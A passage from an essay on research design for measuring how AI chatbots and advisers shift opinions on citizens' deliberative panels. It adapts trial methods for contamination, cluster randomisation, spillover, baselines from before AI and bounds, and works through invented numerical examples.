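The division treats every member as someone who either used AI or didn't. *Poisson regression with adjustment for contamination and non-compliance in cohort studies*, which presents a recent method for estimating the effects of programmes such as cancer screening, does the same. Attendance at a screening appointment is a clear yes or no, but a panel member's AI use can range from reading one search summary to talking to a chatbot for three hours, and she may not report it.

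In every row of this table, the adviser's true effect is 20 points and 90 members of the assisted panel use it.

| What happened on the unassisted panel | Gap | Recorded difference in use | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members received the full influence, and all reported it | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 40 members received the full influence, but only 10 reported it | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 40 members reported using AI, but each received a quarter of the influence | 16 | 0.5 | 32 |
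| 40 members used a different chatbot, which lowered support by 5 points | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |

So secret use makes the corrected estimate too low, and counting trivial use as full use makes it too high. The last row has a medical parallel. *A Novel Method to Adjust Efficacy Estimates* (Simes, Voysey and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of the drug fenofibrate in people with diabetes. Many participants started other drugs during the trial, particularly statins, and those on the placebo did so more often. A commercial chatbot may differ from a panel's adviser as much as a statin differs from fenofibrate, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

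Organisers could record how many hours each member used AI, not just whether they used it. *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* shows that a standard extension of the method then gives a weighted average of the effect of each extra unit, here an hour. But that average covers only the range over which the panels differ. Suppose the first hour with AI moves support by 10 points and each later hour by 1 point. If every member of the unassisted panel has one hour and every member of the assisted panel has six, the gap is 5 points, or 1 point an hour. Organisers would conclude that six hours of AI move support by 6 points. The true figure is 15, because both panels had the first hour and the comparison therefore misses its larger effect.

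The definition of use can also make the method fail. *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data* reanalyses a drug trial in which about 74% of the treatment arm kept to the treatment at all 12 time points. If organisers likewise counted as users only those members who consulted the adviser on all four weekends, a member who consulted it on three would count as a non-user. The adviser would still have influenced her, and the division would wrongly include that influence in the estimated effect on the members counted as users.

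### Members who influence one another

On a panel, one member's AI use almost certainly changes another member's vote, although everything so far assumes it doesn't. Evidence from mixed juries suggests that some kinds of outside influence spread.

Organisers reduce the problem by giving the adviser to whole groups instead of to individuals at the same table. This is called cluster randomisation. People in the same group tend to give similar answers, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers. Torgerson therefore concludes that cluster randomisation needs fewer people than randomising individuals only if contamination exceeds about 30%. In his own tables, however, small groups need fewer people even at 15% contamination. With a modest similarity between members, randomising groups of ten raises the required sample from 116 to 148, while randomising individuals with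 15% contamination raises it to 164. Groups of 100 raise it to 461. Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, similarly expected cluster randomisation to be worthwhile only with high contamination, modest similarity and small groups.

A whole-group lottery prevents only the contamination that passes between members. A member can still use AI on her phone. In the 2019 review, the most common route was staff delivering the treatment to the control arm, which was mentioned in 35% of the trials, slightly ahead of contact between people in different arms. A facilitator who works with the assisted panel on Saturday and the other panel on Sunday could repeat the adviser's arguments without noticing. Separate facilitators would prevent this at little extra cost.

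Assigning whole groups by lottery can also distort recruitment. In one trial that Torgerson describes, people knew which arm they were joining, and nearly twice as many joined the control arm as the other arm. Eldridge, Kerry and Torgerson advise researchers to identify participants before the lottery, which panel organisers can easily do.

### How much information a panel contains

Members who deliberate together are not 100 independent witnesses. The usual adjustment multiplies the required sample by

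1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in a group and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of all variation in opinion that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, people who sat together are no more alike than people who didn't. If it is 1, every group is unanimous. With groups of ten and ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so 100 members provide as much information as about 53 independent people.

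| ρ, with groups of ten | Multiplier | 100 members are worth | Margin of error on the gap between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 92 | 14 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 69 | 17 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 19 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 36 | 23 points |

Torgerson's tables stop at 0.03. A deliberating group could well be higher, since its members spend four weekends trying to convince each other.

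If organisers reshuffle the groups each weekend, the table understates the uncertainty, because influence can spread through the whole panel. The panel becomes one group of 100, and a ρ of only 0.05 gives a multiplier of 5.95. The 100 members then provide only as much information as about 17 independent people, and the margin of error on the gap is about 34 points.

Worse, organisers with one panel of each kind can't estimate ρ. One brilliant speaker, or one expert who made a bad impression, might account for the whole gap between the panels. Even if the adviser has no effect, the assisted panel will finish higher about half the time. The same 200 people could instead form eight panels of 25, four of each kind. If the adviser has no effect, the chance that all four assisted panels finish above all four unassisted ones is only 1 in 70. At a ρ of 0.05, each set of four panels would be worth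 about 45 independent people, compared with 17 for a single panel of 100. Each small panel represents the public less well, but this seems a good trade for testing an adviser.

### Measuring spillover on purpose

Organisers can also measure spillover. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) traces serious work on the subject to a 2008 study by Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran and several other early papers. In the design their study inspired, one lottery sets the share of each group that will receive the treatment, and a second picks which members receive it. Vaccine researchers need this design because a vaccine can protect people who never had it. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that first assigned each village a share of households to receive health counselling, then chose the households by lottery.

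A panel version might have 40 groups of ten. In 20 of them nobody has an adviser, and in the other 20 a lottery gives one to five members. These results are invented:

- In groups without an adviser, 40% of members favour postponement.
- In mixed groups, 48% of the members without an adviser favour it.
- In mixed groups, 62% of the members with an adviser favour it.

The spillover is 48 − 40, or 8 points. For someone in a mixed group, the direct effect of having the adviser is 62 − 48, or 14 points. The total effect is 22 points, and organisers who compared people only within mixed groups would miss more than a third of it.

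This design depends on what *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference, which means that people influence only members of their own group. The groups would have to keep the same members throughout and eat lunch apart. The design also needs a large sample. Even with 400 people and a ρ of 0.1, the margin of error on the 8 points of spillover would be about 15 points.

### When AI has moved both panels

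The harder case is influence that reached everyone before the first meeting. Suppose ambient exposure has raised support for postponement by 15 points across the public. The unassisted panel, which would have finished at 40 without that exposure, finishes at 55. The adviser adds 20 points, so the assisted panel finishes at 75. The gap is 20 points, the same as if the panels had finished at 40 and 60.

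In symbols, let b be support without AI, s the shift that both panels share and e the adviser's effect:

assisted panel = b + s + e

unassisted panel = b + s

Subtracting one panel's result from the other's leaves e and removes s. The trial supplies only two numbers, which aren't enough to determine three unknowns, and a larger sample would just measure the same two numbers more precisely. The division doesn't help either, because the panels don't differ in ambient exposure, so the divisor is zero. Before-and-after ratings also miss the shift, because it happened before the first rating.

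The gap between the assisted and unassisted panels is still a fair measure of what the adviser adds for people who already live with AI, and for some decisions that is enough. But organisers can no longer use the unassisted panel to show what people would have concluded without AI. To estimate that, they need evidence from outside the trial.

### Opinions from before late 2022

One option is to compare current opinion with surveys from before ChatGPT. Suppose a 2021 survey found 42% in favour of postponing space claims for fifty years, and 57% favour it now. AI might account for some of the 15-point rise, but so might cheaper rockets, new Moon missions or a war. Few surveys in 2021 are likely to have asked about a fifty-year wait, and a small change in wording can shift the result by several points.

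A survey that has followed the same people since 2021 would be more useful. Suppose support rose by 18 points among those who later became regular AI users and by 11 among those who never used AI. The extra 7 points might be due to AI use if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but that is a large assumption because the groups differ in age and education. The 7 points also exclude any effect ambient exposure had on both groups, which is what the organisers wanted to measure.

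Organisers could also repeat an old deliberative poll, with the original booklet and questions, and see whether members now end with different opinions. This would at least compare one considered opinion with another. It couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that has happened since, but if the new panel ended with the same opinions as the old one, a large AI effect would be less plausible.

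### Places with little AI

A panel in a place where few people use AI might approximate the missing baseline. AI use in 2025 was 30 percentage points lower in Romania than in Denmark. If support for postponement were 49% in Romania and 55% in Denmark, dividing the 6-point difference by 0.3 would suggest that AI moves its users by 20 points. That estimate assumes AI use caused the whole difference, but Romanians and Danes differ in many other ways that could explain it. Low use doesn't guarantee low ambient exposure either, because a newspaper in a country with few chatbot users can still translate its foreign news by machine.

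Sudden changes in access to chatbots would be better evidence than lasting differences. If a regulator blocked a popular chatbot in one country for two months, researchers could compare how opinion changed there and in a neighbouring country. The block would have nothing to do with anyone's views on asteroids. However, two months may be too short to undo much of the effect of earlier use, and many people would switch to another chatbot.

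### Drawing a line to zero

Organisers might instead estimate AI-free opinion from differences among the members. They would plot each member's vote against her exposure score, fit a straight line, and extend it to a score of zero. If support is 46% among members with a score of 20%, 52% at 40% and 58% at 60%, the estimate is 40%.

The method fails if people with low exposure scores would have held different views from people with high scores even without AI. In the next table, AI raises support by 3 points for every 10 points of exposure, but the people who avoid AI were more cautious about technology from the start.

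| Exposure score | Support in a world without AI | Shift due to AI | Support that organisers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 6 points | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 15 points | 55% |
| 80% | 31% | 24 points | 55% |

The two effects cancel, so the line is flat and reaches 55% at zero. Organisers would conclude that AI had changed nothing. But if the average score is 50%, the AI-free answer is 40%, and AI has produced a majority that wouldn't otherwise exist. Organisers could just as easily make the opposite error and mistake differences in outlook for an effect of AI. As with weighting, adjusting for age and education would help only partly.

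Random errors in the scores also flatten the line. If there were no difference in outlook and the true line ran from 40% at zero to 55% at the average score, scores that were half noise would halve the slope and raise the estimate at zero from 40% to 47.5%. With 100 members whose scores mostly lie between 35% and 65%, the margin of error at zero would be about 34 points. The organisers would also have to assume that the line stays straight near zero, where they have almost no data.

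### What randomised abstention adds

Randomization can break the link between AI exposure and outlook. EGAP's guide describes a study in which researchers sent a randomly chosen set of doctors a letter encouraging flu vaccination. Doctors could ignore it, but because the letters went out at random, any difference in patients' health could be attributed to the letters. Researchers could use the same approach to widen the washout trial suggested earlier, by paying a random half of a large sample to avoid search summaries and websites full of AI text as well as chatbots.

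The method gives the right answer for the people in the last table. If 1,000 people receive the offer and 1,000 don't, and the offer cuts the average exposure score from 50% to 30%, support falls from 55% to 49%. Cutting exposure by 20 points lowers support by 6, so removing all 50 points would lower it by 15, to 40%. Cautious people are equally common in both groups, so their outlook no longer distorts the slope.

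The margin of error is still large. It is 4.4 points on the measured drop of 6, and it grows to 11 points once the line extends to zero, so AI's total influence could be anywhere from 4 to 26 points.

Carry-over is a more serious weakness. If half the influence of the exposure people gave up remains when the researchers ask, support will fall by only 3 points, and the estimate of AI-free support will be 47.5%. Abstaining, like isolation, can also affect votes for reasons unrelated to AI. And the researchers observe only the change between scores of 50% and 30%, so they have to guess what would happen between 30% and zero. Randomised abstention is probably the best available evidence on shared influence, but it measures the effect of recent exposure and would tend to miss convictions that AI helped form years ago.

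### Upper and lower bounds

Often organisers will know only roughly how much contamination there was. They can then publish a range. With a gap of 10 points and 90% use on the assisted panel, suppose the exit interviews suggest that between 20% and 60% of the unassisted panel received the full influence of AI. The adviser's effect lies between

10 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 14 points and 10 / (0.9 − 0.6) = 33 points

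These figures don't account for chance. With 1,000 independent people on each panel, allowing for chance widens the range to between 8 and 48 points. With 100 on each, the range is −13 to 80 points, and organisers would do better to say that they can't estimate the effect.

Another kind of bound requires no assumption about how strongly AI influences people. In the first example, 48 members of the unassisted panel favoured postponement, including 24 of the 40 who had used AI. Nobody knows how those 40 would have voted without it. The AI-free vote for postponement would have been 24 if all of them had opposed it and 64 if all had supported it. The width of this range equals the number of members who had used AI, and the range contains the true AI-free vote, which was also 40.

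The range narrows if organisers are willing to assume that AI turned nobody against postponement, because the AI-free vote then can't have been higher than 48. If they know that 40 members used AI but not which ones, the range widens to between 8 and 88. Members who report a breach help organisers avoid this wider range, which is another reason not to penalise them.

Organisers can calculate from the vote alone how large an influence shared by both panels would have to be to change the result. If the unassisted panel finishes at 55 to 45 in favour of waiting, ambient exposure would have had to raise support by at least 5 points to create that majority. At 80 to 20, it would have had to raise support by at least 30 points. Readers can then judge whether an influence of that size is believable.

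### What to record and publish

Most of these corrections need information that organisers can't reconstruct afterwards. Magill and colleagues call for trials to measure and report what their control arms actually received, and panels should do so from the start. The records should include:

- the number of people invited, volunteering, selected and dropping out, for each panel
- the baseline survey, with each member's exposure score
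- how long each member used the adviser, and on which weekends
- the breach reports, with the date and the product used
- who sat with whom at each session, and which facilitator ran the group
- the model and version behind the adviser, and any AI that the authorship logs show in the materials
- each member's final rating and vote, linked to his or her groups.

Before the first meeting, organisers should publish their definition of AI use and the corrections they plan to make. Otherwise they could try several definitions and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. In the results, they should report the uncorrected gap first, then the corrected estimate, the bounds and the assumptions behind each. They should also publish the value of ρ across groups or panels, because the organisers of the next trial will need it to decide how many people to recruit.

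Some of these records can't be public. If all ten people in a group voted the same way, publishing that group's result would reveal how each of them voted, and a list of breaches might identify who committed them. Organisers could publish totals and keep the detailed records in an archive open only to researchers who agree to protect members' names.
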